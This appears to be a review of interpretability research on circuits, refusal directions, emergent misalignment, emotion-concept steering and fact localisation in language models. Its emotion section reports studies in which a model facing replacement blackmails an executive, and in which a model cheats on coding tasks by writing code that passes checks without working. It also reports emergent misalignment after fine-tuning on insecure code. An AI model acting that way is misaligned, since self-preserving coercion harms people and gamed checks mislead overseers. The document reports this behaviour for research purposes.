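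With the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The numbers are this high partly because a neuron's activity can fit several logical labels. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its value is about 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "*A* or *B*" if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "true", but "*A* and *B*" if the cut-off is 1.5.

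With the second strategy, the researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network, including some for each algorithm.

These counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and two placements of the same algorithm also count as different. But both algorithms matched perfectly, so the tests also didn't establish what the network was computing.

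When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had only one valid interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had only one valid placement. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

Training a network on several logical functions at once, at least up to four, reduced the number of explanations. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same parts for a huge number of tasks, but it is unclear whether the effect could outweigh their size. Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

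### The Lion King demonstration

Researchers often support an explanation by changing one group of neurons and showing that the answer changes. Cammarata did this with a riddle about *The Lion King* in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire that argues that most neurons are understandable. According to Yavuz (2026) in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar". Removing 18 neurons that formed a "Lion King" group in an attribution graph changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at 0.91.

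This is good evidence that the group affects the answer, but it doesn't show whether all 18 neurons were needed or whether a different group would have worked as well. Yavuz also notes that the public write-up does not report how Goodfire chose the size of the group or what values replaced the neurons' original ones.

Yavuz studied these questions with groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, partly because the 32-billion-parameter model was too large for the available hardware, so the results neither confirm nor refute that demonstration.

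Each test question had two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept, for each model, the 10 or 11 it could answer reliably. For each question, Yavuz ran the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the values of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question. The 12 neurons had large measured or estimated effects on the *margin*, which for this question is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". The answer flips from "Scar" to "Simba" when the margin falls below zero.

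| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that all 12 neurons flipped | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions that 12 random neurons flipped | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median over questions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

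The full group was rarely needed to flip the answer. In 8 of the 28 flipped cases, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28, the group contained at least two non-overlapping subsets that each flipped the answer.

The neurons' effects mostly added up, which explains this better and more simply than overdetermination does. Their joint effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of their individual effects. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three disjoint sets of four. If it starts at 7.5, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 share at least four. The group therefore looks much more replaceable in the first case, even though each neuron has the same effect in both.

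Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Disjoint flipping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a starting margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. (A margin of 4 means the model favours the right answer over the intermediate one by about 55 to 1.) Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the first model's results, and the models with smaller margins may differ in other ways too. Still, one would expect some link with confidence if effects add up and the answer flips at a threshold.

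The disjoint subsets also need more testing. Yavuz identified them from the margin and did not check what text the models would generate. Yavuz did check the text for four of the four-neuron subsets on the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B. All four produced "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons, so they were not disjoint.

The groups worked well on rephrasings of their own question but poorly on other questions. When Yavuz applied them to a different question, using values from that question's first step, they lowered the margin by a median of only 9% to 18%, depending on the model. On their own questions, the median reduction was 152% to 189%, and any reduction over 100% flips the answer.

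But the groups' effect on their own questions did not depend entirely on information about Simba. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question still lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect seems to have come from disrupting the right answer. Removing neurons, as Goodfire did, can also give a different result from patching them. For each question in Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz selected 12 neurons based on how much damage zeroing them would do, and then zeroed them. The Lion King answer again changed to "Simba", but the model still answered three other questions correctly, even though patching the original groups had flipped the answers to all three.

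### Twelve neurons and the capital of France

In another study, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. A researcher with this evidence might easily have reported a circuit for recalling capitals.

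Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The values were nearly the same whichever country the question was about, typically 2.53 and typically differing by only 0.12 between questions. Zeroing the neurons had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs for questions of this kind.

These neurons are a cause of the model's performance, but they don't explain why it output Paris. Similarly, a share price can't rise while the exchange is closed, but the exchange being open doesn't explain a 5% rise. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this problem, because it only tests whether the selected neurons matter more than an arbitrary dozen.

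### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same weakness in circuits for a wider range of tasks. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the parts on at least half of these lists.

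Removing any tenth of a model's parts might do damage, so Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of parts from outside it, of the same size and with the same mix of attention heads and MLPs. For most circuits, removing the circuit did clearly more damage than removing the matched set.

They then removed the circuits of other tasks. When the parts were heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The size-matched control had shown that the circuits contained important parts, but these parts were about as important for unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs.

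Addition was an exception. Removing the heads and MLPs that belonged only to the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their task than circuits of heads and MLPs, but they left out most of what mattered on individual prompts. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. The neurons in the task's circuit made up only 3.9% of the list for a typical example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. Features from sparse autoencoders gave results similar to those for neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

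These figures come from one method of estimating effects. A second method gave the same contrast between neurons and larger components but picked out different parts. For heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, measured as the parts they shared divided by all the parts in either. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so in this case the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

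### Two circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for different circuits that do the same job, naming the person who received something. After finding one circuit that worked with everything else set to zero, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

The search produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500 in the model. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit, which is about twice the number that two random sets of those sizes would share. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran the search 20 times, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Even without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points had only 20 connections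 in common.

This is strong evidence that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being the only one that does. Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that the different circuits are all active during normal operation, but their removal tests make this harder to accept. Removing the first circuit lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. If the second circuit normally worked on its own, the behaviour should have survived. Perhaps the shared connections are essential, or removing so many connections disrupts the rest of the network.

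The search may also create some of the variety. It selects circuits that work alone and whose removal destroys the behaviour, and choosing about a thousand connections to meet both criteria is a little like training a new network. Running the same search on a randomised network would show how much of the result the search can produce by itself.

One of the smallest circuits suggests how this could happen. Its three connections run from the input through the first MLP and head 7 of layer 10 to the output, and on its own it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. With the rest of the network switched off, the head might succeed by lowering the logit of "John", which appears twice in the sentence, more than that of "Mary". The full model appears to solve the task quite differently.

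In the full model, cutting any one of these three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. This is hard to interpret, because one cut should already break the chain. The second cut must therefore lower accuracy through other routes.

A stricter definition of the behaviour narrows the range of circuits that fit. Chen, Jin and colleagues used another search method to look for circuits that either chose the right name or matched the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Across different random starts, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% under the first criterion and 34% under the second. Many of the alternatives may fit only because choosing between two names is an easy test.

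A model can also use several mechanisms for a single task. When Chen, Jin and colleagues banned the three-connection chain, their search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, but it still found good ones for each order of the two names separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. A circuit found on one variant reproduced the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs.

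### Is it a problem if several explanations fit?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the possibility that having several explanations is harmless. If each explanation helps people predict and control the model, they may not care whether it is the only one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a well-known precedent from physics, since they describe the world in different terms but make the same experimental predictions.

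Competing circuits usually reproduce the same outputs on the prompts that researchers used to find them, but they may fail on other versions of the task. They also make different predictions about interventions. If four neurons were the only cause of an answer, changing other neurons should not affect it. If changing a separate set also changes the answer, the first four are not the only cause. An engineer who relied on those four to block an unwanted answer could miss the second set.

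Another reply is that different circuits may implement the same algorithm, in which case the disagreement is only about location. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a test for whether two models share an algorithm, which can be run without specifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model that should preserve its algorithm, then check whether the two models' activations are as similar to each other as each model's activations are to those of its own variants. A score of 1 means the models are indistinguishable by this comparison, and 0 means they are always distinguishable.

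They first tried it on networks built from six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43. Pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the task of naming the recipient, pairs of GPT-2 models averaged 0.73 and pairs of Pythia models averaged 0.92, but GPT-2 models scored only 0.13 against Pythia models. This matches earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

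So it may be possible to tell broad kinds of algorithm apart without finding a unique circuit. But Sun and Toneva made their language-model variants by altering parts outside the circuits that earlier researchers reported. If several circuits with little overlap fit equally well, a part outside one of them may belong to another, and altering that part might change the algorithm.

An explanation can also be useful without naming one particular set of parts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If the same is true of the riddle, it could be correct to say that neurons about *The Lion King* produce the answer, even if more than one set of 18 can change it.

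## Have claims that one direction or feature controls a behaviour held up?

When many neurons push the residual stream the same way, a researcher can study their combined effect without deciding which neurons matter, so describing a behaviour by a direction can seem to avoid the problem of competing circuits. Several of the best-known claims in interpretability are that one direction or feature controls a whole behaviour. Most have held up in the sense that intervening on the direction or feature changes the behaviour. The stronger reading, that nothing else causes the behaviour, has held up much less well.

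### Refusal

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. They found it by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse even harmless requests. But the difference between two averages is always a single vector, so this method would have produced one direction even if the model used several.

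Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used an optimisation procedure to search for directions that affect refusal. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole *cones* of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basis directions **b** that uses no negative amounts:

**r** = λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λₙ**b**ₙ, where every λ is at least 0 and at least one is positive

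The effect became less reliable as the researchers added dimensions, though more slowly in larger models. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

The basis directions are at right angles, but they may still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction at right angles to the original one, and intervening on either changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers, because those layers can mix the two. They then looked for directions whose strength stayed almost unchanged in every layer when they intervened on the others, and found several that still affected refusal.

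This is good evidence against a unique refusal direction. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses several mechanisms, because the search selected directions by how the model behaves when someone intervenes on them. Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which may have made fully distinct mechanisms harder to find.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of requests for help with crime, requests too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that look harmful. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. The safety-related directions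 formed one group, and those for missing information or abilities formed another.

A cosine similarity of 0.5 may be weaker evidence of shared structure than it seems, because ten of the 11 directions used the same harmless prompts for comparison. When three averages differ in unrelated ways, subtracting one of them from each of the other two still gives directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Directions from the same harmless prompts to other kinds of harmless request would be a useful control.

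Steering gives separate evidence that the refusal directions have something in common. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The wording of the refusals varied more between directions. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human.

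These near-identical rates partly reflect how strongly the models were steered, since a model that refuses almost everything can show little difference between directions. Qwen-7B was an exception, as the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about 50%. But sparse autoencoders also suggested a shared core, because a small set of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, alongside many that were specific to one or a few. Each direction could therefore be a different mixture of shared and specific features. Joad and colleagues say that they did not use the interventions to establish that these directions normally mediate refusal.

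The 2024 result therefore survives as a finding about control. The claim that refusal has only one direction does not.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on code with deliberate security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow bad examples to broad misbehaviour is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause. From the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after training on bad examples. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

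The strongest feature, "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

The same experiments suggested more than one cause. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different sets of bad examples produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that none matched the effect of any single feature.

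The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. That makes the feature a promising early warning, but the extra activity was evidently not enough to cause misalignment by itself.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar variety of features in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

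Researchers also disagree about whether different kinds of bad training data produce the same misalignment direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that the directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the data. It was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Even rewriting the medical advice as code, with the same content, produced a direction whose similarity to the original was only 0.46. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. So there does not seem to be a single misalignment direction for every case.

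Li and colleagues could also predict misbehaviour without finding a direction for it. The closer a prompt's activations in the original model were to those of the training prompts, the worse the retrained model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that superficial features of the training data, such as response length, strongly affected the results, and that there is only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment.

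*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct test of a small set of directions. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same responses twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing them as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small group of directions that existed before any bad training. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random group of the same size changed nothing. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

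Few studies test a claim both ways with random controls, so this is some of the better evidence in the debate. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked that learning rather than its spread to broader misbehaviour. The experiment is also evidence for control by a group of directions rather than a single one, and it covers only one model.

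### One direction, many causes

Many parts can write to the same direction in the residual stream, and their contributions add up. Write **h** for the stream at some layer, **h**₀ for the starting vector and **h**₁ to **h**ₙ for the outputs of all the heads and MLPs before that layer. If **v** is a direction of length 1, the stream's position along it is:

**v** · **h** = **v** · **h**₀ + **v** · **h**₁ + … + **v** · **h**ₙ

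Each term is one part's contribution. Forty heads that contribute 0.1 each move the stream as far along **v** as one head that contributes 4. If the later layers respond only to the stream's position along **v**, they behave the same in both cases. With the forty heads, the stream's position along **v** fully explains how the later layers behave, but that position has a distributed cause. Similarly, an automatic sell order may depend only on whether a share price has fallen below $50, although thousands of trades put it there.

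Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced a misalignment direction back to the attention heads that contribute to it. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical, financial or sports advice and calculated a direction for each. They then patched the outputs of 368 heads, one at a time, from the retrained model into the original and measured how far each patch moved the activations towards the direction.

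Patching in the five strongest heads together moved the original model 22% of the way to the retrained one for medical advice, 48% for financial advice and 52% for sports advice. The rest of the shift must have come from other heads, the MLPs or interactions among them. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models.

Haseeb and Tahir also did the reverse, giving the five heads in each retrained model the outputs they would have had in the original:

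| Training data | Misaligned answers, no intervention | Five strongest heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

A few heads matter a great deal but are not the whole cause. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the direction may also capture differences in style or content between aligned and misaligned answers.

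### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, without claiming that the model feels anything. To find a direction for each emotion, they had the model write stories in which a character felt it, averaged the model's activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions.

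In one test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how often it resorted to blackmail when they steered it with a strength of 0.05, meaning a push 5% as large as the typical activation vector:

| Push | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
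| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. In a second test, the model was given seven programming tasks that had no honest solution, but it could cheat by writing code that passed the checks without doing the job. It cheated about 5% of the time when pushed 0.1 away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when pushed 0.1 towards it.

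Steering also changed which activities the model said it preferred. The researchers ranked 64 activities by Elo score, a measure also used to rate chess players. Steering more strongly towards "blissful" raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, enough that the model would choose it about 77% of the time over an activity it had previously liked equally. Steering equally strongly towards "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

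These effects are large, but they don't measure each direction's share of the cause. Pushing away from "desperate" eliminated blackmail, and so did pushing towards "calm", so the shares would add up to 200%. The two directions may partly be opposite ends of one scale, since the "calm" direction makes the word "desperate" less likely. Pushing towards "happy" and pushing towards "sad" each reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad.

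A single score can also hide a change in behaviour. The blackmail rate peaked at a mild push towards "angry" and then declined. With a strong push, the model exposed the affair to the entire company instead of using it as a threat.

How much the unsteered model relies on a direction also depends on how far it moves along that direction by itself. If the response is roughly linear:

Ordinary contribution ≈ natural movement along the direction × effect per unit of push

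The push of 0.05 towards "desperate" added 50 percentage points to the blackmail rate. Suppose the blackmail scenario naturally moves the activations 0.01 along that direction, compared with a similar scenario that gives no cause for desperation. Desperation would then account for about 10 points of the ordinary 22% rate. If the natural movement were only 0.002, desperation would account for about 2 points, even though the steering result would be the same. These estimates assume a linear response and could be wrong, since the results for anger show that the response isn't always linear.

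Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence that the directions play a part in ordinary behaviour. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, those that led to more blackmail tended to have more "desperate" activity, even before the model began its answer. However, a more threatening scenario could increase both desperation and blackmail without one causing the other. Their evidence on preferences is broader. For 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's activity and the model's unsteered preferences closely predicted the effect of steering (*r* = 0.85). The researchers say that emotion concepts are not the only causes of these behaviours and that many other representations and circuits are probably involved.

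### Similar features can have different effects

A feature's label is a poor predictor of how the feature affects a model's output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary notes, describes two features that respond to the word "green" and to related contexts. Both were active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

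The two features had different effects because they connected to different later features. The one that changed the answer fed features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Someone who had tested it only on the question about grass might have concluded that it had no effect on the model's answers about green.

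Anthropic also tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, using a blackmail scenario. Only one led the model to blackmail. That feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. "Desperation" may therefore be too broad a name for what steering changes.

A feature's later connections help predict its effect, but only modestly. Claude Opus 4.7 was tested on predicting which feature in a group of three to five similar ones would change the model's answer. Across ten groups, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.446 with the usual feature descriptions and 0.355 when the later connections were added.

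Context matters even for a single direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break down the effect of a small push on the probability of words that express a concept:

Effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

*Capacity* is how much the push changes the model's output overall. *Responsiveness* is how much room the concept's words have to become more or less likely. If their total probability is *q*, responsiveness is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 0.5 when *q* is 50% and about 0.1 when *q* is 1%. *Alignment* is the correlation between how much each word's logit changes and whether the word belongs to the concept. If it is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

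All three factors depend on the text the model is processing. In tests of 50 concepts in four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of words that were already most likely. Successful steering may therefore depend on other parts of the model having already made the behaviour plausible. If steering along a direction fails in one context, that direction may still matter in others.

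### Stored facts

The same confusion between changing an output and finding its source arose in research on how models store facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing* to locate where a fact is stored. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" until the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original activations at one place at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

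MLPs in the middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one such MLP to insert a new fact, and the model gave the new answer even when they rephrased the question. The edit's success seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing that layer should work better than editing others. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that an edit's success was essentially unrelated to where tracing located the fact. The result held across other methods of locating and editing facts, and across several models and datasets. Edits to the early and middle layers worked well even when tracing located the fact elsewhere.

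Both methods can work as intended and still disagree, because an edit can override a fact without changing the place where it is stored. Suppose an MLP in layer 17 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that adds 10 to the logit of "Boston" will change the answer, even though layer 6 contributed nothing to the original answer. The edit's success therefore doesn't show that layer 6 stored the fact.

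Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where facts are stored, but their result means a successful edit doesn't confirm the location that tracing suggests. Whole layers are also a coarse unit for locating facts, and newer work tests individual neurons instead.

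## Which behaviours do come from a few parts?

Some narrow choices, such as whether the next word is "is" or "are", depend mostly on a few parts. Recalling a fact or answering a science question usually involves many more. To compare behaviours fairly, researchers need to measure how much of each behaviour the same number of parts can produce.

### Concentration curves

A researcher can do this by ranking the parts by their estimated effects, keeping only the top *k*, ablating or patching the rest, and recording the score. Repeating this for many values of *k* gives a *concentration curve*. The height of the curve is the circuit's *faithfulness*, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define as:

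Faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

Here "nothing" means every part is ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model scores 0 and the top five parts alone score 3.2. Those five parts then have a faithfulness of 0.8, so the curve starts steeply and soon flattens. If 100 parts contributed equally and their effects added up, the curve would be a straight line, and reaching 0.8 would take 80 parts.

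The curve can also rise above 1 when a circuit leaves out parts that lower the score, such as GPT-2's negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure the average gap between the curve and 1, in either direction, over circuits of every size. A gap near 0 means even very small circuits match the model.

A circuit with only one of two interchangeable parts still has a faithfulness of 1, so one curve is not enough to detect redundancy. Arora and colleagues therefore plot a second curve, which shows how much of the score remains when they remove only the circuit. If much of the score remains, the circuit was not the only cause.

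The curve gives only an upper limit on how many parts a behaviour needs, because a better ranking might find a smaller set. Mueller and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on the task of naming the recipient. Ranking connections by patching each one separately gave a gap of 0.49, while a faster method that only estimates the effects gave 0.01. They suggest that the slower method did badly partly because it took too long to run on as many examples, and partly because the effects of patching connections separately may not predict the effect of patching them together. Using only the slower method would have made the behaviour look much more distributed than it is.

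### Subject-verb agreement and state capitals

Subject-verb agreement is one of the best examples of a behaviour with a concentrated cause. Arora and colleagues studied it in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, using four kinds of sentence. They kept the highest-ranked neurons and set all the others to their average activations. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results.

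Many of these neurons also have roles that make sense. In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are generally in the middle layers and encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Those at "cars" are in the last layers and encode whether the verb that follows should be singular or plural. One of the middle-layer neurons responds to plural nouns in several languages.

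The attention heads kept running in these tests, so the 200 neurons account only for the MLPs' part of the computation. The attention heads' contribution to agreement can also be concentrated, at least in Pythia-1b, where a single head accounts for 68% of the swing.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of Llama trained to follow instructions answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They identified 257 neurons with large estimated effects, chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Rescaling the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, made the model name the capitals of other states.

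By rescaling one neuron in the "say a capital" group, the researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. This is strong evidence that one step of the reasoning depends heavily on one neuron. That step is the same for every question, though, so the neuron helps explain why the model names a capital instead of a state, but not why it names Austin. The 23 neurons also don't show how few neurons the whole answer depends on, because the researchers chose them for their descriptions.

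### How the task and the unit change the curve

Mueller and colleagues compared several tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the smallest gap that any of their methods achieved, first with individual connections as the unit and then with whole heads and MLPs:

| Task | Connections | Heads and MLPs | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
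| Multiple choice, answer in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| School science, easy | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| School science, hard | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

If a curve jumped from 0 to 1 once the circuit included 1% of the connections, the gap would be about 0.01, and a jump at 18% would give a gap of about 0.18. Real curves rise more gradually, but the comparison suggests that science questions need a much larger share of the network than naming the recipient does. The random circuits are a useful control. Mueller and colleagues measured no circuits with between 50% and 100% of the connections, so their calculation gives a gap of 0.75 when even half of the connections recover nothing.

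The causes of a model's answers to science questions may look distributed partly because the questions differ from each other. A question about magnets and one about digestion probably require different knowledge, so a single circuit for both has to include the parts used for each. Each answer could therefore have fewer causes than the task as a whole.

The middle column shows how much the choice of unit matters. Whole heads and MLPs do worse partly because Mueller and colleagues, when measuring a circuit's size, count a head as all of its outgoing connections. Arora and colleagues found an even larger difference within the MLPs. When they described the MLPs by the coordinates of their output vectors instead of by their neurons, the circuits for agreement were about 100 times as large. Each neuron's contribution appears as small changes in thousands of output coordinates.

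The model's choice between "is" and "are" looks less concentrated when we count connections between neurons instead of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of agreement. Both counts are reasonable, so whether the behaviour seems to come from a few parts depends on whether we describe it as 200 neurons or 100,000 connections.

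The results also depend on the comparison prompt, because patching misses any parts the model needs for both prompts. They depend, too, on what researchers substitute for the parts they remove. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the ablation method often change faithfulness scores significantly.

### Readable neurons and distributed facts

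In late 2026, several researchers argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

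Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages. It has one job if only strong activations count, and perhaps two related jobs otherwise.

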